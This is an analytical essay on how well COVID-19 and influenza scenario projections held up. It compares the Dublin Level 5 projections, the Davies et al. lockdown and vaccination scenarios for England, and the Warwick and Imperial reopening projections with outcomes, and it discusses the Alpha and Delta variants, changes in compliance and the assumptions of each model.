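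The probabilities can also change as data arrive. *Adaptive multi-model ensembles for improved epidemic projections and decision support* describes a method that selects individual simulated curves from the influenza hub according to how well they match the season so far. Selecting curves this way can improve a projection for the rest of the winter, but it also turns a comparison of policies into a forecast, because curves from a policy that nobody adopted will tend not to be selected.

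### Are differences more reliable than levels?

When a projection misses, modellers often say that what mattered was the difference between scenarios. Loo, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario Projections of COVID-19 Burden in the US, 2024-2025*, make this argument about the hub's projections for April 2024 to April 2025. Nine teams compared having no vaccine recommendation with recommending vaccination for high-risk groups or for everybody. Their combined projection put the main peak in December or January, but the largest wave came in August, followed by a smaller one in January.

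The 95% intervals for weekly deaths contained close to 95% of the outcomes, but they were also wide. In the worst-case scenario, the interval for deaths over the year ran from 18,000 to 115,000.

Loo and colleagues attribute the mistimed waves to variants. The scenarios assumed that the virus escaped immunity at a steady rate, but the variant that spread in the summer had high immune escape and the one that spread in the winter had very little. They write that a divergence from the outcome "does not undermine the robustness of the projections". This goes too far, because they also cite the good coverage for deaths as support, and agreement can support a projection only if some divergence could count against it.

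Their narrower claim, that the relative benefits of the vaccine programmes should hold even though the timing was wrong, is partly right. Vaccination started in September, so it could not prevent admissions in an August wave. If it prevents 15% of admissions from September onwards, it prevents about 11% of the annual total when a quarter of the year's admissions come before September, and 7.5% when half do. The percentage benefit over no vaccination therefore depends on timing. The comparison between vaccinating everyone and vaccinating only high-risk groups depends less on timing, because an early wave reduces both benefits by a similar proportion.

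Relative differences are reliable when both scenarios share the same error, as with Omicron's severity in England. Suppose the true figures are 100,000 infections without a measure and 80,000 with it:

| Error in the model | Without the measure | With the measure | Infections prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Both figures 10% too high | 110,000 | 88,000 | 22,000 |
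| Only the first figure 10% too high | 110,000 | 80,000 | 30,000 |

Suppose the true share prevented is 20%. If both projections are 10% too high, the difference between them is also 10% too large, but the share prevented is still 20%. If only the higher projection is 10% too high, the difference is 50% too large. An error in one projection distorts the difference more when the difference is small compared with the projections.

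A proxy period supplies the estimated effect of the measure, and an error in that estimate affects only the scenario with the measure. If the borrowed cut in R is too large, as the Welsh one was for England, the lockdown projection is too low, the no-lockdown projection is unchanged, and the difference between them is too large by the same amount. The general claim about differences is therefore much weaker for projections of restrictions than for, say, two vaccine programmes that use the same vaccine.

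Narrow intervals are not much reassurance. RespiCompass' *RSV Round 1 (2025/26)*, a page from the European scenario hub, includes a summary of the hub's 2024–25 projections. Influenza consultations among people over 65 would be 36% higher than the year before, with an interval from 2% lower to 92% higher. Raising vaccine coverage by 10% would cut them by 6%, with an interval of 6% to 7%. The estimated effect of vaccination looks far more certain than the size of the season, but the models shared a set of assumptions, and none of the scenarios allowed for a vaccine that matched the circulating strain poorly. (The hub has also completed a round on RSV immunisation for newborns, but had not yet published its results on that page.)

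A projected difference between two scenarios is also harder to check than a projected level, because checking it requires two outcomes for the same place and time. *Assessing the Impact of Timing and Coverage of United States COVID-19 Vaccination* (Nande, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) reports the US hub's projections for April 2025 to April 2026. Vaccinating high-risk groups would prevent 90,000 hospitalisations compared with no vaccination (95% interval 53,000 to 126,000), and extending vaccination to everyone eligible would prevent another 26,000. Starting in late June instead of mid-August would prevent a further 15,000, although that interval runs from 3,000 more hospitalisations to 33,000 fewer. Hospitals cannot count the admissions that would have occurred in the same year without vaccination.

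The best substitute for observing both scenarios in the same place is to compare places that differ only in the policy, ideally because it was assigned at random. Health authorities could randomize the start date of a vaccination campaign. Governments would find it much harder to randomize lockdowns, and regions that choose different restrictions usually differ in other ways too. When a government follows one of the scenarios closely, the outcome can test the level projected for that scenario. A large error is good reason to doubt the projected difference between the scenarios as well, but an accurate projection leaves the other scenario's level untested.

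## Cases in which the assumed policy was followed

Ireland stayed at Level 5, the strictest of its five levels of restrictions, throughout February and March 2021. England locked down in January 2021 and then reopened in steps that the government had announced in advance. Modellers made projections for policies close to these, so the outcomes are a better test of their models than usual.

### Dublin under Level 5

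*An age-structured SEIR model for COVID-19 incidence in Dublin, Ireland* (2021) projects cases from 1 February to 30 March 2021 under several levels of restrictions. Jaouimaa, Dempsey and colleagues published the projections after that period had ended, but fitted the model only to data up to 31 January.

The team knew of no large Irish contact survey. It used a contact matrix for 16 age groups that other researchers had estimated from surveys elsewhere in Europe and from population data. It then divided the eleven months since the start of the epidemic into 12 policy regimes and gave each one a scaling factor, which multiplies every number in the matrix. A factor of 0.5 halves contacts between all age groups. The team searched for the 12 factors with which a compartmental model best reproduced the cumulative number of reported cases. The study's 2021 preprint lists them:

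| Policy regime | Dates | Scaling factor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 29 February to 11 March 2020 | 1.270 | 0.904 to 1.935 |
| Schools closed, then bars | 12 to 26 March | 2.312 | 1.777 to 2.722 |
| First lockdown | 27 March to 18 May | 0.176 | 0.148 to 0.205 |
| First easing | 19 May to 7 June | 0.003 | under 0.001 to 0.021 |
| Second easing | 8 to 28 June | 0.169 | 0.100 to 0.293 |
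| Third easing | 29 June to 17 August | 0.485 | 0.399 to 0.546 |
| Level 2 | 18 August to 17 September | 0.466 | 0.388 to 0.557 |
| Level 3 | 18 September to 20 October | 0.398 | 0.339 to 0.462 |
| Level 5 | 21 October to 30 November | 0.118 | 0.072 to 0.165 |
| Level 3 with shops and restaurants open | 1 to 18 December | 1.041 | 0.761 to 1.408 |
| Christmas | 19 December to 3 January 2021 | 0.829 | 0.589 to 1.099 |
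| Level 5 with schools and construction closed | 4 to 31 January | 0.015 | under 0.001 to 0.124 |

These factors can't be pure measures of contact. Taken literally, they would mean that people in Dublin had far more contacts after schools closed than before, and then almost stopped meeting when the first lockdown eased. Jaouimaa and colleagues attribute the high value in March to panic buying, travel and perhaps gatherings before the expected lockdown. But anything else that changes the number of reported cases, such as wider testing, also affects the factors. Because cases lag behind infections, a regime of two or three weeks provides little data of its own, and an error in one factor can cause an opposite error in the next.

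The team needed one factor for each official level to make its projections. Levels 3 and 5 had each occurred twice, and the team chose the earlier period for both, so it used autumn 2020, when schools were open, to represent Level 5. Levels 1 and 4 had never occurred, so the team used the midpoint between the factors on either side, 0.868 for Level 1 and 0.258 for Level 4.

The interval for Level 4, 0.232 to 0.286, is narrower than the intervals for Levels 3 and 5, although nobody had observed Level 4. This is because averaging the values for the other two levels lets their errors partly cancel, and because the calculation leaves out any doubt about whether Level 4 lies halfway between them. The model has an R₀ of 3.4, so before any immunity, R would be 1.35 at Level 3, 0.88 at Level 4 and 0.40 at Level 5. The doubt matters because R at Level 4 would be 1 if that level lay 63% of the way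 from Level 5 to Level 3 instead of halfway.

### An outcome that matched the wrong scenario

| Scenario, 1 February to 30 March 2021 | Projected cases | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Level 5 | 2,500 | 1,600 to 7,200 |
| Level 3, then Level 5 from 2 March | 8,700 | 6,000 to 21,100 |
| Level 2, then Level 5 from 2 March | 11,800 | 7,500 to 30,600 |
| Level 3 | 12,200 | 7,800 to 30,700 |
| No restrictions | 507,300 | 179,700 to 873,500 |
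| **Actual, under Level 5** | **15,334** | |

Dublin had six times as many cases as the central projection for Level 5, and more than twice the upper limit. That number falls within the intervals for three milder policies that Ireland did not follow. Whatever raised cases under Level 5 would probably have raised them under Level 3 too, so this doesn't mean that Level 3 would have been enough.

Differences between the assumed and actual rules do not explain why the projection was too low. At the start of February schools were still closed, and special schools were due to reopen at half capacity on the 11th, so the rules were at first stricter than in the autumn. January 2021 would have been a closer match, but its factor is about one-eighth of the autumn factor, so using it would have lowered the projection further.

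Vaccination doesn't explain the error either. When the team approximated its effect by removing all contacts of people aged 70 and over, the Level 5 projection fell only slightly, to 2,300 cases.

### Weaker compliance or a new variant

Jaouimaa and colleagues suggest that the public may not have taken this Level 5 as seriously as the previous one. Irish data give this some support. According to The Journal's *Jetting off on summer holidays this year is 'unrealistic'*, Philip Nolan, who chaired Ireland's epidemic modelling group, said in early February that people were staying at home less than in the first lockdown, but he saw no evidence that social contact had begun to rise. Contact did rise later that month, with household visits up by about a third since late January, The Journal reported. *Social Activity Measure March 22nd*, a survey by the research institute ESRI, found that the share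 of people who had close contact with others during home visits grew from 3.1% in early February to 6.7% in late March.

Most people were still being careful. ESRI found that about half of adults met nobody from outside their household over a 48-hour period in the last week of February. It also found that self-reported compliance had slipped slightly by 8 March but still averaged 6.21 out of 7. BreakingNews.ie's *Public behaviour does not match feelings on lockdown research finds* even reports that measures of compliance had been rising. The team's explanation depends on a comparison between early 2021 and the autumn, which none of these figures provides.

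Jaouimaa and colleagues do not mention the Alpha variant when they discuss the miss. It was already spreading in England during Ireland's autumn lockdown, but became dominant in Ireland only afterwards. According to The Journal, it accounted for one in four Irish cases by the start of January and nine in ten by mid-February. The Health Protection Surveillance Centre (2021) identified it in 6,623 of the 7,538 cases sequenced between mid-December and 10 April.

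In The Journal's *Case numbers between 400 and 500 at the start of March*, Nolan estimated that Alpha was 30% to 60% more transmissible and said people were trying as hard as before. The average number of close contacts had risen 14%, from 2.1 to 2.4. On these figures, Alpha had a much larger effect than the change in behaviour during February.

In the team's model, though, cases would have kept falling even with Alpha, because raising an R of 0.40 by 30% to 60% gives only 0.52 to 0.64. The actual number of cases levelled off at around 200 a day after 15 February.

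The reason is how long people stay infectious in the model. Most people with symptoms remain fully infectious for about nine days, two before symptoms begin and seven while they wait for a test result. This lengthens the time between one infection and the next, so R has to be lower to produce the same fall in cases. An R of 0.40 in such a model halves cases roughly every 13 days. With a generation interval of five days, the same decline corresponds to an R of about 0.76. Alpha would raise that to between 0.99 and 1.22, enough to stop the decline without any change in behaviour.

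The projection was already far too low in the first two weeks, so neither Alpha nor compliance accounts for the whole error. If Dublin had about 200 cases a day from mid-February, roughly 6,600 of the 15,334 cases must have come earlier, more than twice the number projected for all eight weeks. Many of these people had caught the virus in January, so behaviour in February could not have affected their number.

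The model probably started February with too few infected people. Its factor for January implies an R of 0.05, which would mean the virus had almost stopped spreading. Reporting also changed. Nolan said the health service had resumed testing close contacts, which finds infections that would otherwise go unreported. At least a fifth of the Irish cases notified between 7 and 20 February had no symptoms when tested, according to the Health Protection Surveillance Centre.

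The projection's interval reflected only the uncertainty in the scaling factors. The properties of the virus, the testing delay and R₀ were fixed.

The model projected that Level 5 would prevent 9,700 cases compared with Level 3. But if Alpha raised the Level 3 value of R in the same proportion as the Level 5 value, from 1.35 to between 1.8 and 2.2, cases under Level 3 would have grown much faster than projected. The model therefore probably underestimated the benefit of Level 5, even though Level 5 did much worse than projected.

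### Four lockdowns and three rates of vaccination

In their study of Alpha, Davies and colleagues projected deaths in England from 15 December 2020 to 30 June 2021. Unlike the Dublin model, theirs included the new variant. They built four scenarios for restrictions from 1 January on movement recorded in earlier periods:

- the first half of October 2020, under moderate restrictions
- the November 2020 lockdown, with schools open
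- the November lockdown, with schools closed until 15 February
- the first lockdown in spring 2020, also with schools closed until 15 February

In the three lockdown scenarios, movement returned gradually to its October level between 1 March and 1 April. The team combined each scenario with three rates of vaccination. The table gives projected deaths.

| People vaccinated per week | October | November, schools open | November, schools closed | Spring 2020 |
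|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 216,000 | 146,000 | 147,000 | 149,000 |
| 200,000 | 202,000 | 137,000 | 129,000 | 119,000 |
| 2 million | 140,000 | 98,900 | 81,000 | 58,200 |

Without vaccines, the strictest lockdown saves no more lives than the mildest. It prevents more infections in January and February, but leaves more people susceptible when restrictions end, and the virus reaches them in the spring. With 2 million vaccinations a week, many of those people are protected by then, and the strictest lockdown prevents about 40,000 more deaths than the mildest. Anyone who used these projections to judge whether to close schools also had to judge how fast vaccination would go.

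### Which scenario came true?

The available death figures allow only a rough comparison. Panovska-Griffiths, Swallow and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical and agent-based modelling of the transmissibility of different SARS-CoV-2 variants*, put reported COVID-19 deaths in England up to July 2021 at more than 122,000. Subtracting Knock and colleagues' figure of 48,600 for the first wave leaves about 73,000 deaths over the following year. The two sources may define a COVID-19 death differently, but the 73,000 includes deaths in the autumn before 15 December, so the total for the projection period was very probably lower.

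The projection of 216,000 deaths assumed October's restrictions and no vaccines. England instead imposed a lockdown on 5 January and vaccinated people quickly, so a lower death toll does not show that the modelling was alarmist. In the scenario of 2 million vaccinations a week, about 19 million people would have had a vaccine by 8 March, or 43% of England's roughly 44 million adults. *Non-pharmaceutical interventions, vaccination, and the SARS-CoV-2 delta variant in England* (Sonabend, Whittles and colleagues, 2021) reports that 43% of adults had received a first dose by that date. Only 2% had received a second, and the projections assumed full protection immediately after one dose, so the scenario matched the pace of vaccination better than its effect.

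That leaves two candidates, November's movement with schools closed and the movement of spring 2020. The November scenario projected 81,000 deaths (95% interval 77,600 to 84,200), which was at least a tenth too high. The spring scenario projected 58,200 (56,100 to 60,300), which may have been close. The contact survey described earlier also suggests that spring was the better match, because adults in the third lockdown had 12% fewer contacts than in the first lockdown, in spring 2020, and 17% fewer than in November. Someone choosing by scenario name might still choose November because it was the more recent lockdown.

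Neither scenario matches the actual reopening in the spring. England's schools stayed closed until 8 March, three weeks longer than assumed, and indoor hospitality did not reopen until 17 May. A slower reopening prevents deaths, so both projections would have been lower with the actual timetable. The spring 2020 scenario might then have been too low, and the November one might have been about right. Comparing the original projections with the total number of deaths therefore does not show which proxy was better. To find out, someone would have to rerun the model with the actual dates.

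### Six projections of England's reopening

The reopening offers a longer test. The government planned four steps, starting with schools on 8 March and ending with the removal of all legal limits on social contact. It kept to the timetable until the last step, which it delayed from 21 June to 19 July. A team at the University of Warwick produced six sets of projections over this period. *Comparison of the 2021 COVID-19 roadmap projections against public health data* (Keeling, Dyson and colleagues, 2022) compares them with what happened.

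The model represents behaviour by a single quantity, "precautionary behaviour", which includes lockdown rules, voluntary caution, masks and testing. For the early projections, the team matched each planned step with a past period under similar restrictions and assumed similar compliance. In February, for example, it used behaviour from the January lockdown for the first stage, with schools reopened, and behaviour from September 2020 for the fourth. For the two stages in between, it mixed these in proportions of 70 to 30 and 30 to 70. No past period could represent a final stage without restrictions, so the team tried three values of R before accounting for immunity: 3.0, 3.6 and 4.0.

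| Date of projection (2021) | Hospital admissions compared with the projection | Main errors in the assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | Inside wide 95% intervals in late 2021, but a long autumn plateau was missed | No Delta, too little caution, vaccine protection too low, vaccination too fast |
| 29 March | Inside the interval until late August | No Delta, too little caution |
| 4 May | Above the central projection, mostly inside the interval until September | No Delta, too little caution |
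| 8 June | Below the default projection, but inside the interval for more effective vaccines until September | Vaccine protection against Delta too low, too little caution |
| 6 July | Mostly inside the combined range of the scenarios | Sudden changes in social contact in June and July |
| 12 October | Above the projections in late October, and again when Omicron arrived | Caution misjudged, little data on waning immunity, no Omicron |

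The March projection looks like the best, but two large errors in it offset each other. In the version that allowed for a 10% seasonal drop in transmission, the central line followed admissions closely until their peak in late July. The team expected people to mix much more after each step than they did, and it left out Delta, which it later estimated to be 67% more transmissible than Alpha. For the third step, it had assumed an R of 2.53 before accounting for immunity. If people had behaved as assumed, Delta would have raised that to about 4.2, and admissions would have been far higher than projected.

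In May the same two errors no longer balanced, because Delta's effect was larger. The central projection showed admissions staying roughly level until the final step, but they had begun to climb by then. Because R was expected to be close to 1, even a small error could mean that admissions grew exponentially instead of staying level.

### Why reopening differed from past periods

The team underestimated how cautious people would be in each of its first four projections. It had expected behaviour to change as soon as the rules did, which is roughly what had happened when governments imposed restrictions. People reacted much more slowly when restrictions ended. A proxy period taken from when rules were tightening can therefore be a poor guide to behaviour under the same rules during a reopening. The law limits how much people can mix, but many people mix much less than it allows.

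The government followed the plan closely up to the third step, so it would be hard to excuse this error by saying the scenario did not happen. If behaviour counts as part of the model, as the previous section suggested it should, this was model error. Delta is harder to classify. The projections explicitly assumed that the dominant variant would not change, but a reader planning for the summer needed to know what would happen if it did.

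Assumptions about vaccines caused the largest error in June. By default, the team assumed that two doses of the AstraZeneca vaccine prevented 90% of hospital admissions with Delta. A month later it used 94%. This change reduces the remaining risk from 10% to 6%, so it cuts projected admissions among people with two doses by 40%, before counting any effect on the spread of infection.

### What updating could and could not fix

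Later projections were not always more accurate. March's central line was closer to actual admissions than May's, and June's default was too high. Updating was still useful, because each new version started from the current level of infection and replaced some guesses with measurements.

The clearest benefit came in June, when Delta had been a "variant of concern" for barely a month and only three weeks had passed since the third step, too few to separate the step's effect from Delta's. Keeling and colleagues told the government that a delay would lower the peak, allow more vaccination and give time to learn how well vaccines worked against Delta. By 6 July they knew that protection against hospital admission was close to their most optimistic assumption. They also had enough evidence to replace an assumed sudden return to normal life with several gradual ones.

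New data can also be misleading. Transmission rose sharply in early July, then fell abruptly after 11 July. Sonabend and colleagues at Imperial College write that they and other advisers took the rise for a late effect of the third step. They now think it came mainly from gatherings during the European football championship, particularly among young men. The "pingdemic", when a contact-tracing app told large numbers of people to isolate, also contributed to the fall. A modeller who had used early July to represent transmission under the third step would have projected far too much spread.

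Updating also takes time. Results went through two expert committees before reaching ministers, and a change of policy took effect nearly two weeks after the latest data used in the projection that informed it.

Keeling and colleagues conclude that the projections were reliable enough to be useful. That seems fair for the question the government most needed answered, which was whether reopening would overwhelm hospitals. Except for June's, the projections generally put admissions below the earlier peaks of 3,099 and 4,134 a day, and admissions did stay below them. The comparison is weaker as a test of the model, because the team assessed its own work by eye rather than with a formal score, and counted outcomes as successes if they fell inside intervals that were sometimes very wide.

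### Imperial's projections for the final step

Sonabend and colleagues estimated that lifting all restrictions on 21 June would have led to a peak of 3,900 hospital admissions a day (95% interval 1,500 to 5,700). Waiting until 19 July reduced the projected peak to 1,400 (700 to 1,700). Panovska-Griffiths and colleagues, who simulated individuals and their contacts, also found in June that a month's delay would greatly reduce the resurgence but not prevent it.

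The Imperial team assumed that contacts would rise gradually over the 11 weeks after 19 July, to between 40% and 100% above their level under the third step. Its projections matched hospital admissions and deaths up to 16 September, which supports the assumption of a gradual rise. But this check covered only eight weeks, before contacts were due to reach their maximum. It also tested only the July reopening, so the estimated benefit of the delay still depends on an untested projection of what would have happened if England had reopened on 21 June.
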